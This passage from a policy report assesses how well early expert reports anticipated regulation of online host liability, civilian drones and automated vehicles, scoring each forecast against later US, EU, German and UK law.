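Section 230 excluded copyright, so online services still faced large claims over users' files. In 1993 a federal judge in Florida had held a bulletin board operator liable for copyrighted photographs even though the operator denied uploading them. The Clinton administration's working group opposed a general exemption for online services in 1995. Telephone and internet companies then agreed to support the 1998 copyright bill only if it limited their liability.

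The result was a system called notice and takedown. A copyright owner who finds an unauthorised copy sends the host a notice. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the user, who can object in a counter-notice. If the user objects, the host puts the material back in 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. A host that follows these rules and closes the accounts of repeat infringers is generally safe from damages. It has no general duty to search for infringing files, but it must act if it becomes aware of them.

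The 1986 report's largest omission on copyright was that it did not propose making hosts part of enforcement, although it discussed owners, consumers, equipment makers and a possible new federal agency. This was probably partly because the analysts expected bulletin boards to multiply until nobody could watch them all. Users instead gathered on a few very large services, which gave copyright owners a convenient place to send complaints.

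### Europe and the position in 2026

The European Union's e-commerce directive of June 2000 applies one rule to both libel and copyright. A host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor users. The directive is close to the American system for copyright, but it gives hosts less protection than Section 230 for everything else.

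Politicians later thought this was too weak for the largest companies. Under a 2019 copyright directive, major video and music platforms are liable for unlicensed uploads unless they make their best efforts to obtain a licence and to block works that owners have identified.

The Digital Services Act of 2022, which has applied in full since February 2024, kept the directive's basic protection from liability and added duties. Hosts must let people report illegal material and explain their decisions to the users affected, and online platforms must also handle complaints. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the wider risks from their services, such as harm to elections or children. They must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to some of their data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission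 imposed the first in December 2025, ordering the social network X to pay €120 million over its verification badges, advertising records and restrictions on researchers.

American law in 2026 still rests mainly on Section 230 and the 1998 Act. Congress removed Section 230 protection for some sex-trafficking claims in 2018. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal procedure. The law extends notice and takedown beyond copyright, but it lacks the counter-notice that lets users object to copyright takedowns.

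### Could experts have foreseen the problem?

The question of whether operators are liable for what their users post was already in the news in the 1980s, although OTA could not reasonably have been expected to foresee Facebook's size or business model. In 1984 the police arrested Thomas Tcimpidis, who ran a bulletin board in Los Angeles, because a user had posted stolen telephone card numbers on it. The legal scholar Eric Goldman recounts in *System Operator Liability* that prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but the national press covered the arrest and some operators shut down their boards rather than face the same risk.

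Lawyers quickly took up the question of bulletin board operators' liability. Gilbert's law review article, *Computer Bulletin Board Operator Liability for User Misuse* (1985), appeared a year before OTA's copyright report, and Trubow (1986) followed with an article on defamatory posts. In *Electronic Networks and Computer Bulletin Boards*, Goldman argued that operators will leave the business if the law holds them liable too readily, but that many injured people will have no remedy if it never does. Legislators still argue about Section 230 in much the same terms.

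The National Research Council's *Rights and Responsibilities of Participants in Networked Communities* (1994) grew out of a November 1992 workshop, held more than three years before Section 230 became law. Its chapter on legal issues records a bulletin board advocate's plea to "just leave us alone". In the mid-1990s a *Michigan Law Review* note, *Computer Bulletin Board Operator Liability for Users' Infringing Acts*, argued for judging operators under contributory infringement rules, which depend largely on what a person knew. Knowledge is also important in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998.

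OTA's staff had noticed an issue that specialists were already discussing, but did not develop it into a question for Congress in either the copyright report or the 1990 chapter on access. The exact form of Section 230 was much harder to predict, since it was a response to a ruling less than nine months old.

### Scoring the two reports

| Subject | Issue | Instrument | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
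| 1986: private copying will defeat ordinary enforcement | Right | Right about a royalty and its limits | No date; the royalty came in 1992 |
| 1986: digital locks will threaten public access | Right | Partly right; described the bans but did not call them likely | No date; the Act came in 1998 |
| 1986: liability of hosts | One sentence | **Omission**: notice and takedown | None |
| 1990: telephone and cable competition, universal service | Right, but already under debate | Mostly right, from a long list | No date; the Act came in 1996 |
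| 1990: concentrated media ownership | Right about the trend | Wrong; Congress loosened the limits | None |
| 1990: navigational tools as a bottleneck | Right | Partly right, in Europe only | No date; the European law came in 2022 |
| 1990: liability for users' posts | One footnote, about common carriers | **Omission**: Section 230 | None |

It would be too generous to count the two liability rows as successes just because the relevant words appear somewhere in the reports. The 1990 report's summary listed five policy areas for Congress, from equal access to network security, but did not suggest that responsibility for users' posts might need a law.

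## Civilian drones

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment long before consumers could buy cheap drones, so early American advice on regulating them came mainly from committees appointed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace. Before writing a difficult rule, the FAA can charter an aviation rulemaking committee, an advisory board of companies, associations and public agencies with a stake in the subject. It did this before each of its main drone rules, so one can compare the recommendations with the rules almost line by line. Because the committee members were helping to write those rules, the differences and delays are more informative than the matches.

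### The 2009 committee and the 2016 rule

The FAA (2008) wanted rules because police and aerial photographers had mistaken its guidance on model aircraft for permission to fly small drones at work. In April 2008 it chartered the Small UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee, with 20 members from drone makers, pilots' and model flyers' associations, police chiefs and federal agencies. UAS stands for "unmanned aircraft system", the official term for a drone with its controls and radio link. The committee's *Comprehensive Set of Recommendations for sUAS Regulatory Development* (2009) reads like a draft regulation. Much of it depends on the assumption that someone on the ground must watch for other aircraft and steer the drone out of their way.

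The FAA issued the rule in June 2016, seven years and three months after the report. *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) created Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, and pilots still call the rule "Part 107."

| Subject | 2009 committee | Part 107, as issued in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Up to 55 pounds, in four groups with different rules | Under 55 pounds, one set of rules |
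| Time of day | Sunrise to sunset | Also twilight, with lights |
| Distance | In sight, and within 1,500 feet to one mile, depending on weight | In sight |
| Height | 400 to 1,200 feet, depending on weight and place | 400 feet, or higher close to a structure |
| Top speed | 87 knots, less for the lightest groups | 87 knots |
| Right of way | Drone yields to all other aircraft | Same |
| People below | No flight over open-air crowds | No flight over anyone outside the operation, unless under cover |
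| Pilot | Aged 18, with training, a written test and an instructor's endorsement; no licence for the lightest group | Aged 16, with a written test and a security check |
| Pilot's health | Medical certificate, or proof of good sight and hearing | No certificate |
| Aircraft | Maker declares that it meets industry standards | No certificate; pilot inspects it before flight |
| Exceptions | Operator shows that the risk is below a set threshold | Operator applies for a waiver |

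The committee predicted the rules for flying well but was less accurate about how the FAA would approve pilots and machines, where the final rule was much less demanding. When it proposed the rule, the FAA (2015) explained that it had tried until November 2013 to turn the committee's advice into a single rule for the widest possible range of small drones. But federal law required every aircraft to have an airworthiness certificate, and the FAA had no power to exempt drones until Congress granted it in February 2012. A standard certificate took three to five years to obtain, by which time a small drone's design would be obsolete. The FAA therefore decided to begin with the least risky flights and leave the rest for later rules. Once it had excluded the riskier flights, it could treat all small drones alike and drop most of the committee's paperwork.

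The committee had also thought that granting waivers for flights that did not fit the rules would be expensive for the FAA and unpredictable for operators. It preferred a standard test of risk that anyone could meet. The FAA chose waivers because the technology was changing quickly. Both choices were reasonable, but the committee was right that companies wanting to fly routinely beyond their pilots' sight would need something more predictable. Those companies were still waiting for it ten years later.

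A smaller error concerned legal form. The committee wrote its recommendations for a special federal regulation that would allow some initial flights. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association also expected a special regulation in its news item *FAA releases small UAS regulatory recommendations*. The FAA instead added a permanent part to its rules.

### The September 2015 deadline

In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of February 2012, Congress ordered the safe integration of civil drones into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. On that date, Part 107 was still only a proposal. Most businesses needed an individual exemption to fly legally, and the Transportation Department granted thousands before the final rule. No rule allowed routine commercial flights by larger drones, or by any drone beyond its pilot's sight. More than 11 years after the deadline, the FAA's *Public Involvement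 and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* still describes full integration as work in progress.

Although the statutory deadline was an order, not a forecast, it implied that three and a half years would be enough. The FAA's 2015 proposal gives a technical reason why this was too short. Conventional aircraft can detect one another with transponders and collision-warning equipment, which were too large and heavy for small drones. The same Act was more useful in giving the FAA the power to let drones fly without airworthiness certificates, which both the exemptions and Part 107 relied on.

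### Registration in 25 days

Registration moved much faster. In October 2015 the Transportation Department announced that it would create a national drone register, which officials wanted ready for the Christmas sales. The department's task force of 25 organisations, including Amazon and Walmart, met for three days in early November, according to AOPA. The UAS Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) followed on 21 November.

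The task force members wanted owners to register any drone weighing between 250 grams and 55 pounds. They based the lower limit on an estimate of how likely a falling drone was to kill someone. Route Fifty (2015) reported that each owner would register once, regardless of how many drones they had. The members knew their agreement was a delicate compromise. Next TV's *Task Force Advises Weight, Age Limits on Drone Registry* quotes their request that the FAA reconvene them if it made significant changes.

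The FAA published its rule on 16 December, 25 days after the report, and skipped the usual round of public comment. It kept the weight limits and the single registration. The main difference was a $5 fee. The task force had wanted registration to be free, but the FAA said the law on aircraft registration required it to charge.

The larger problem was legal authority. The 2012 Act barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft that hobbyists flew under the safety guidelines of a "community-based" organisation. The 2009 committee, which included the Academy of Model Aeronautics, had recommended an exemption with similar wording. John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the registration rule in court, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court annulled it as it applied to model aircraft. Congress restored the rule in a defence bill that December and repealed the ban on new rules for hobbyists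 in October 2018.

Lawyers outside the process had seen the risk. *Task Force Makes Drone Registration Recommendations*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster dated 2 December 2015, asked in its full title on what authority the FAA could act, and Snell & Wilmer's *Almost Ready to Fly* said that legal challenges might follow. The task force had a narrower job. According to Kaplan Kirsch, another law firm, the department asked it which drones owners should register, how they should register them, and how they should prove registration and mark the aircraft. An advisory board that answers only the questions it is given can design a workable scheme but miss the main threat to it, in this case a challenge to the agency's legal authority.

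### Remote identification

A registration number on a drone is of little use to a police officer watching it from the ground. In June 2017 the FAA chartered a committee of more than 70 members to recommend a way of identifying drones in flight. It reported on 30 September and described two methods. A drone could broadcast its identity and position by radio to nearby receivers, or send them over the internet to a service that the authorities could consult. The committee thought some drones should use either method and more capable ones should use both. The members could not agree which drones the rule should cover, partly because of model aircraft.

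The FAA's proposal of December 2019 would have required nearly every drone to connect over the internet to a private service supplier during flight, and most drones to broadcast as well. The FAA received about 53,000 comments, and many commenters objected that rural areas lacked mobile coverage, that suppliers would charge subscriptions, and that private companies would hold records of everyone's flights. The FAA had also recruited eight companies to help design the network, and their work revealed technical and regulatory problems that the agency had not expected.

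The final rule, published in January 2021, dropped the network requirement. A drone must broadcast its own position and that of either its control station or, if it uses an add-on module, its take-off point. Drones without the equipment may fly only at approved sites. The rule came three years and three months after the report, and the FAA did not begin full enforcement until March 2024. The committee was right about broadcasting, but it gave the network method equal standing and does not seem to have anticipated how unpopular or difficult that method would prove.

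The rule also went against the earlier committee's 2009 suggestion that drones might one day carry ADS-B Out, the equipment many conventional aircraft use to broadcast their positions. By 2021 the FAA feared that large numbers of drones would overload the frequencies, so it barred most small drones from using the equipment without permission.

### Flight beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 requires a drone to stay within sight of its pilot or an observer, which rules out most long deliveries and pipeline inspections unless the operator has a waiver. In June 2021 the FAA set up a committee to propose rules for longer flights. According to Drone Pilot Ground School (2026), a training company, the committee included Amazon Prime Air and Wing, a delivery firm owned by Google's parent company. In March 2022 the committee recommended a new Part 108.

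Their most disputed proposal concerned right of way. A drone can electronically detect a conventional aircraft that broadcasts its position, but many small aircraft do not. The committee proposed that at low altitude, away from airports, pilots of aircraft that don't broadcast should give way to drones. Members from conventional aviation objected. The 2009 committee had taken the opposite view, writing that drone crews "must assume that other pilots cannot see their aircraft" and so must avoid other aircraft themselves. That argument is still strong, because a drone remains hard to see from a cockpit and giving it priority doesn't help the other pilot avoid it.

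The FAA published its Part 108 proposal on 7 August 2025. According to the business aviation association NBAA (2025), the proposal was based partly on the committee's more than 70 recommendations. The table compares the proposal with the recommendations on four points.

| Subject | 2022 committee | Part 108 proposal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right of way | Drones have priority over some silent aircraft | Same, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the densest areas |
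| Aircraft | Maker declares that it meets accepted standards | Same |
| People | New qualification for individual pilots | No pilot licence; the FAA would approve the operating organisation |
| Security | Not a main subject | Background checks for some staff, cybersecurity policies and limits on where drones are made |

The row on aircraft shows a late success for the 2009 committee. The FAA left the committee's idea of manufacturer declarations out of Part 107, but it is central to the newer proposal.

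The FAA had not published a final rule by early December 2026, four years and nine months after the committee reported. Congress had told it in May 2024 to publish a proposal within four months. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") traces part of the delay to the White House office that reviews regulations, which had not cleared the draft when President Biden left office and returned it to the FAA. President Trump then ordered a final rule within 240 days. The FAA missed that deadline, which the news site DroneXL (2026) put at 1 February 2026, counting from the order, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) put at 2 April, counting from the proposal.

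DroneXL blames the dispute over right of way for the delays. This is plausible for the delay in 2026, because in January the FAA reopened public comments for 14 days and asked particularly about that provision and related equipment (Crowell & Moring, *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*, 2026). It does not explain the earlier delay. The FAA sent its final text to the White House on 10 July (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026). On 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, Ryan reported that the review was still under way (*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). Ryan also noted that the Government Accountability Office had found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and conventional aircraft.

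### Privacy, security and foreign manufacture

Many experts outside these committees expected drones to change privacy law. In December 2011 the American Civil Liberties Union called for limits on police drones, and the legal scholar Ryan Calo suggested in an essay that the sight of drones overhead might finally push lawmakers to update privacy law. A few months later the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, joined more than 100 organisations and experts in asking the FAA for privacy rules.

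The FAA's committees were a poor place to raise privacy concerns. The 2009 committee had no member from a privacy group, and its report has sections on cloud clearance, crew rest and alcohol but none on privacy. In 2015 the FAA called privacy "beyond the scope" of its small-drone rule. It pointed to state law and to talks that another agency was organising, and those talks produced voluntary guidelines in 2016. EPIC took the FAA to court, but judges dismissed that case and a later one without deciding whether the FAA had to act on privacy.

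The United States still has no federal privacy rule written for drones. The experts had identified a real concern, but legislators acted on it mostly at the state level. More than a dozen states require the police to get a warrant for at least some drone surveillance. No federal agency was clearly responsible for drone privacy, because the FAA is a safety agency and Congress has not passed a general privacy law.

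Security had much more influence on federal rules. In spring 2016 the FAA asked another committee how small drones might safely fly over people. The committee took about a month to recommend four categories based mainly on the risk of injury, as *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released* (2016) describes. Security agencies then objected that police could not identify a drone above a crowd. The FAA delayed the rule until it had settled remote identification, and amended Part 107 in 2021, nearly five years after the report. The amendment also uses four categories but defines them differently.

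Foreign manufacture became an issue later still. DJI, a Chinese company, came to dominate the American market after launching a cheap camera drone in 2013. Congress barred the armed forces from buying Chinese drones in December 2019 and extended the restriction to other federal agencies four years later. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving most new foreign-made models, though people may keep flying the ones they own. The Part 108 proposal would also require drones to be made in the United States or a country with a suitable airworthiness agreement. According to FLYING, the government was also preparing a separate rule to let power stations and other sensitive sites request restrictions on nearby drone flights.

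The 2009 committee could hardly have predicted DJI's success. The later committees had less excuse, but the FAA had asked them about identification and flight safety, not supply chains. The restrictions on foreign drones came from defence and communications policy, in which the aviation committees had no role.

### Europe from Riga to the 2019 rules

European officials and companies met in Riga on 6 March 2015, two weeks after the FAA proposed Part 107. In the Riga Declaration they agreed on five principles:

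- Rules should be proportionate to the risk of each flight.
- The European Union should write common rules immediately.
- Industry and governments should develop the technology and standards for full integration.
- Public acceptance, including respect for privacy and security, is essential to growth.
- The operator is responsible for how a drone is used.

The declaration also suggested electronic identity chips for drones, and its signatories wanted businesses to be able to offer drone services everywhere in Europe from 2016.

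The European Union adopted its detailed rules in March and May 2019, and they began to apply on 31 December 2020. They sort flights into three categories. In the "open" category, a drone under 25 kilograms may fly within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres without prior approval. In the "specific" category, which includes most flights beyond the pilot's sight, the operator usually assesses the risk and gets permission from the national authority. The "certified" category is for the riskiest flights, such as carrying passengers, and is regulated much like conventional aviation.

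These rules follow the declaration closely in substance, and many drones must now identify themselves electronically. Europe kept a version of the network method that the FAA dropped, but only in designated zones with heavy drone traffic. The close match is less surprising because the European Commission took part in the meeting and later wrote the rules. The declaration's timing was badly wrong, as businesses got common rules about five years later than the signatories had hoped. This was largely because EU law left drones under 150 kilograms to national governments until Parliament and the member states changed it in 2018.

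Europe dealt with privacy more directly. Operators must register any drone weighing at least 250 grams. They must also register if a lighter drone carries a camera or other sensor that can record personal data, unless it is a toy. The Union could rely on such a modest rule because its general data protection law already covered most recordings of identifiable people. American privacy groups were asking an aviation agency to fill a much larger gap in privacy law.

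### Scoring the case

The FAA chose the subject of each committee, so its members earn little credit for naming the right issue.

| Who expected or proposed what | Issue | Instrument | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 committee: rules for small commercial drones | Right, but assigned | Right on most flying limits, wrong on pilots and aircraft | No date; seven years and three months |
| Congress, 2012: full integration by September 2015 | Right | Partly right; exemptions came first, then a narrow rule | Wrong |
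| 2015 task force: online registration above 250 grams | Right, but assigned | Right, but unlawful for hobbyists until Congress acted | Right; 25 days |
| 2017 committee: identification by radio or internet | Right, but assigned | Half right; the FAA dropped the internet method | No date; three years and three months |
| 2022 committee: a new Part 108 | Right, but assigned | Mostly right so far, judging by the proposal | Final rule still pending |
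| Privacy groups, 2011–12: drones need privacy rules | Right | Wrong for federal law, partly right for the states | No date |
| Riga signatories, 2015: common European rules based on risk | Right, but already on the agenda | Right, and the Commission wrote them | Wrong by about five years |
| Limits on foreign-made drones | **Omission** by the FAA's early committees | None | None |

The committees were well placed to predict regulation because they helped draft it and the regulator was willing to act, but their advice often took years to become law. Most of the obstacles lay outside the engineering questions they had studied. The FAA lacked the power to exempt drones from certification, security agencies wanted a way to identify drones first, and the White House sent back a draft. The registration rule avoided most of these delays, but it is the only one of the FAA's three finished rules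 that a court has partly struck down.

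## Automated driving

An automated driving system is a computer that steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a person. American officials began paying for studies of its legal problems in the early 1990s, nearly 20 years before any state passed a law on the subject. These studies are a better test of foresight than the work of the committees that advised on drones, because the researchers were working much further ahead of regulation and were not drafting a rule. But they expected a different kind of system from the one that was eventually developed.

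### The automated highway

In December 1991 Congress told the Department of Transportation to have an automated road or test track running by 1997. Engineers planned to build much of the guidance into the road. In one leading design, a driver would enter a reserved lane and hand over control, and the car would follow magnets set in the surface. Cars would exchange data by radio so they could travel close together in "platoons", letting each lane carry more traffic.

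A consortium of nine core members, including Bechtel, General Motors and California's transport department, began work in October 1994. In August 1997 it demonstrated its technology on a 7.6-mile stretch of motorway near San Diego, where eight Buicks drove themselves in a platoon about 20 feet apart. The Federal Highway Administration also sponsored an outside review, the National Research Council's *National Automated Highway System Research Program*. The federal transport department soon ended its support for the consortium and moved on to systems that assist a human driver.

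At the same demonstration, a team from Carnegie Mellon University showed vehicles that relied on cameras and radar instead of magnets. Two years earlier, researchers from the university had crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Later self-driving cars, which use ordinary roads, developed from this line of work.

The legal studies belonged to the highway programme, so they mostly assumed roads equipped for automation. *Legal, Institutional and Societal Issues*, part of the programme's preliminary research, predicted that automated highways would face more legal and social obstacles than any other "intelligent" road service then planned. It named the certification of vehicles and operators, product liability, and who would pay. The industry was worried enough about liability to spend a two-day meeting on it in Washington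 in February 1997, recorded in the National Automated Highway System Consortium's *Joint Workshop on Liability Issues in Advanced Vehicle Control* (1997).

In *Tort Reform and "Smart" Highways*, a report for Virginia's transport researchers, Ayers listed ways governments might deal with liability: regulate the technology, cap damages by statute, have the federal government cover companies' losses, or rely on disclaimers, insurance and compulsory pooling of risk. Some of these options made most sense for roads fitted with magnets and roadside computers. A state that ran this equipment would have been partly driving the car, so injured people would have had reason to sue it. Once companies had put the whole system inside the vehicle, the public road agency was a much less obvious defendant.

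These studies were right that liability and certification would become central legal questions, but their lists of remedies were less accurate as predictions. Congress has not capped damages for automated cars or promised to cover manufacturers' losses. Insurance is the main exception. California, for example, makes companies show $5 million in insurance or equivalent security before they test on public roads.

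### Levels of automation

In January 2014, SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, published a six-level scale for comparing automated driving systems. The federal government adopted it in 2016.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and supervise |
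| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions, and stops safely if it fails | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

The main legal divide is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the person is still the driver, so traffic law needs little change. At Level 3 lawmakers must decide whether the person may look away and who is responsible for a crash that happens while they do. This is why *Preparing for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a guide for state safety offices and the police, directs most of its advice at Levels 3 to 5. An automated highway would have been roughly Level 4, but only in its reserved lanes.

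### Early laws and a five-year forecast

Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in June 2011, after lobbying by Google, which had been testing modified Toyotas in California. The law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for self-driving cars, and the department issued Google's first test licence in May 2012. California passed its own law that September. At the signing ceremony, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years.

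Brin's prediction was nearly right if a trial counts. In April 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, invited members of the public near Phoenix to ride in its cars with an employee behind the wheel. But it did not open rides without an employee to the general public there until October 2020, or in San Francisco until June 2024. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer 2026) reports that by July 2026 the leading companies were selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week. These services still cover only selected areas, and most people have never had the chance to use one.

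A company's founder also has reasons to be optimistic in public. *Traversing Technology Trajectories* (Klaessig, 2021) uses the term "promissory claims" for statements that assure investors a technology will succeed, and notes that the people who make them usually don't later decide whether a product is acceptable. Legislators who act on such a claim can easily act too soon.

California's legislature set only a few conditions for automated driving and left the details to the motor vehicle department, with a deadline of January 2015. The department issued rules for tests with a human driver in 2014, but its rules for cars without one took effect only in April 2018. The delay mattered less than it might have, because the cars were late too. The first laws came years before there was a product to regulate, the opposite of the regulatory lag people usually complain about.

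### RAND's advice in 2014

The research institute RAND published *Autonomous Vehicle Technology: A Guide for Policymakers* in January 2014. Its analysts expected responsibility for crashes to shift from drivers to manufacturers. They feared that this could keep useful technology off the road, since a carmaker would pay for the crashes its system caused but earn nothing from those it prevented. They wrote that Congress could respond by overriding state liability law, or that courts could give more weight to a system's overall benefits when judging whether its design was defective.

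They did not urge lawmakers to do any of this yet. They thought that heavy intervention was premature and that governments should eventually allow automated cars that were safer than the average human driver. They also warned that states might pass conflicting laws.

Much of this has held up. The states did produce a patchwork of rules, which companies still complain about. American courts have applied ordinary negligence and product liability law, even to new kinds of claim. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Level 2 Autopilot, and held it liable for about $243 million. The threat of such verdicts has not stopped companies from expanding, so the analysts' main worry looks exaggerated so far, but they presented it as a risk to watch, which is hard to prove wrong.

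RAND's guide also discussed radio links between vehicles, an idea left over from the connected road. The Oregon Department of Transportation likewise reviewed the policy questions around automated vehicles as part of a project on "connected" vehicles and cooperative systems. In January 2017 the federal regulator proposed to require radio links in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. The government's current position is almost the opposite of the 1990s plan. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer 2026) reports that the Transportation Department, in its September 2026 strategy, expects automated vehicles to work on existing roads and asks road owners for no special investment in the foreseeable future.

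### New powers that Congress never granted

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety standards. Carmakers certify their own compliance, and new models need no government approval before they go on sale. A car with ordinary controls that meets the standards can therefore carry an automated driving system without federal permission. States control licensing, registration, traffic law and insurance. Kohler and Colbert Taylor (2015), in *Current law and potential legal issues*, described this division of powers and NHTSA's stated interest in regulating the technology.

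In March 2016, researchers at the Transportation Department's Volpe Center published a study of which standards might impede automated driving, summarised in Automotive Fleet's *Legal Hurdles of Self-Driving Cars Studied by NHTSA* (2016). They found few problems for cars of conventional design but more for vehicles without steering wheels or pedals, because many standards were written on the assumption that a human would drive.

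The Volpe researchers' forecast was one of the best in the case. NHTSA amended its crash protection standards for automated vehicles in March 2022. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Advances AV Framework* (NHTSA, September 2025), the department announced three more rulemakings, saying that the standards were decades old. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) covers a June 2026 proposal to let cars built only for automated driving omit the brake pedal. NHTSA also plans to revise the standards on lights, mirrors, windscreen wipers, dashboard controls and sun visors. The researchers were right about the problem and the remedy, but they gave no date, and the agency is still making the changes ten years later.

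The department's forecast of its own powers was less accurate. Its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016 asked companies to submit a voluntary safety assessment covering 15 subjects. It also described powers that Congress might need to give NHTSA, including powers to approve automated vehicles before sale and to order dangerous ones off the road immediately. The next administration replaced the policy a year later with shorter guidance that dropped these ideas, and Congress has granted neither power.

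The House of Representatives passed a different kind of bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, by voice vote on 6 September 2017. It would have stopped states from regulating how automated vehicles perform. After a transition, it would also have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 vehicles a year that were exempt from some safety standards, up from the existing limit of 2,500. A Senate committee approved a similar bill that October, but several senators objected to its safety provisions and it never reached a full Senate vote. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended. Anyone who predicted a federal statute after the House vote would have been wrong, as were the people who expected a recombinant DNA law in 1977. The legislation failed in both cases for some of the same reasons, including a dispute over state powers.

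### Federal law in late 2026

The United States still has no federal statute on the safety of automated vehicles. Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released a new SELF DRIVE Act in January 2026 that would be the first (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It would set safety standards, override state laws and allow cars without manual controls (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee approved it in February by 12 votes to 11. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, but she told colleagues she still expected a bipartisan law (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

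Safety groups objected to the draft's federal safety provisions as well as to the loss of state powers. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the subcommittee that the draft would let companies deploy vehicles without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. The draft also required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did.

Congress has moved faster on automated trucks than on automated cars. On 22 May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion bill that includes the first federal rules for automated trucks crossing state lines. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) doubted whether Congress would also agree on cars. The BUILD America bill was still not law in mid-November. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that campaigners wanted the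 Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, to abandon it. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chairman, said he would not start from scratch. Like the bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, this one will lapse in early January unless it becomes law first.

Meanwhile, NHTSA has used its existing powers. In July it allowed Amazon-owned Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals into commercial service each year for two years. The House tried to raise that 2,500-vehicle limit in 2017. The agency expects companies to use this exemption procedure. In September it opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, which also lacks manual controls, because Tesla had deployed it in Austin without an exemption (Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

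The larger gap is the lack of a federal standard for how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA now plans to write one, starting with an advance notice, an early document that only asks for comments. The Office of Management and Budget gave October 2026 as the date for that notice in the government's list of planned rules. The agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and repeatable tests for them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026) repeats the promise, but the strategy is not binding. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still called the path to a comprehensive federal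 framework uncertain.

### Germany's ethics commission

The German transport ministry set up an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, led the 14-member commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a Catholic bishop. It presented 20 rules on 20 June 2017.

Germany's first law on automated driving came into force the day after the commission published its recommendations, but the Bundestag had already passed it on 30 March. The act allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road while a system drove, provided they stayed ready to take over. It also required the car to record whether the driver or the system was in control, and doubled the maximum compensation for some crashes. The commission asked for a similar record, but only after the act had passed, so the match does not count as a successful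 prediction.

The act of July 2021 is the proper comparison. It allowed Level 4 vehicles without a driver in approved areas.

| Commission's rule, 2017 | German law after the 2021 act |
|---|---|
| The state must license and monitor automated vehicles | Adopted, with separate approvals for the vehicle and its operating area |
| The car must reach a safe condition by itself in an emergency | Adopted |
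| Human life comes before property and animals | Adopted in similar terms |
| No choosing between people by age, sex or other personal features | Adopted |
| Responsibility moves from drivers to makers and operators | Partly; makers gained duties, but the vehicle's keeper and insurer still pay victims first |
| An independent agency should learn from accidents | Not created |

Parliament therefore enacted much of what could be made a legal duty. Several of the other rules are statements of principle, such as the aim of making roads safer for everyone. The act also created a role that the rules had not mentioned, the "technical supervisor", who watches over the vehicle from a distance and can switch it off. The ministry that had appointed the commission also prepared the bill, so most of the agreement between the rules and the act reflects the commission's influence rather than accurate prediction.

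### The Law Commissions and the Automated Vehicles Act

The British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to design the law on automated driving. They began work in 2018, held three public consultations and reported in January 2022 with 75 recommendations. The Automated Vehicles Act became law 28 months later, on 20 May 2024.

The Act keeps almost the whole structure of the Commissions' report, including all the provisions described here. A government body decides whether a vehicle can safely drive itself, and a company must be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who must be ready to take over on request but is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act also makes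 it a crime to market a driver-assistance system as self-driving, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame.

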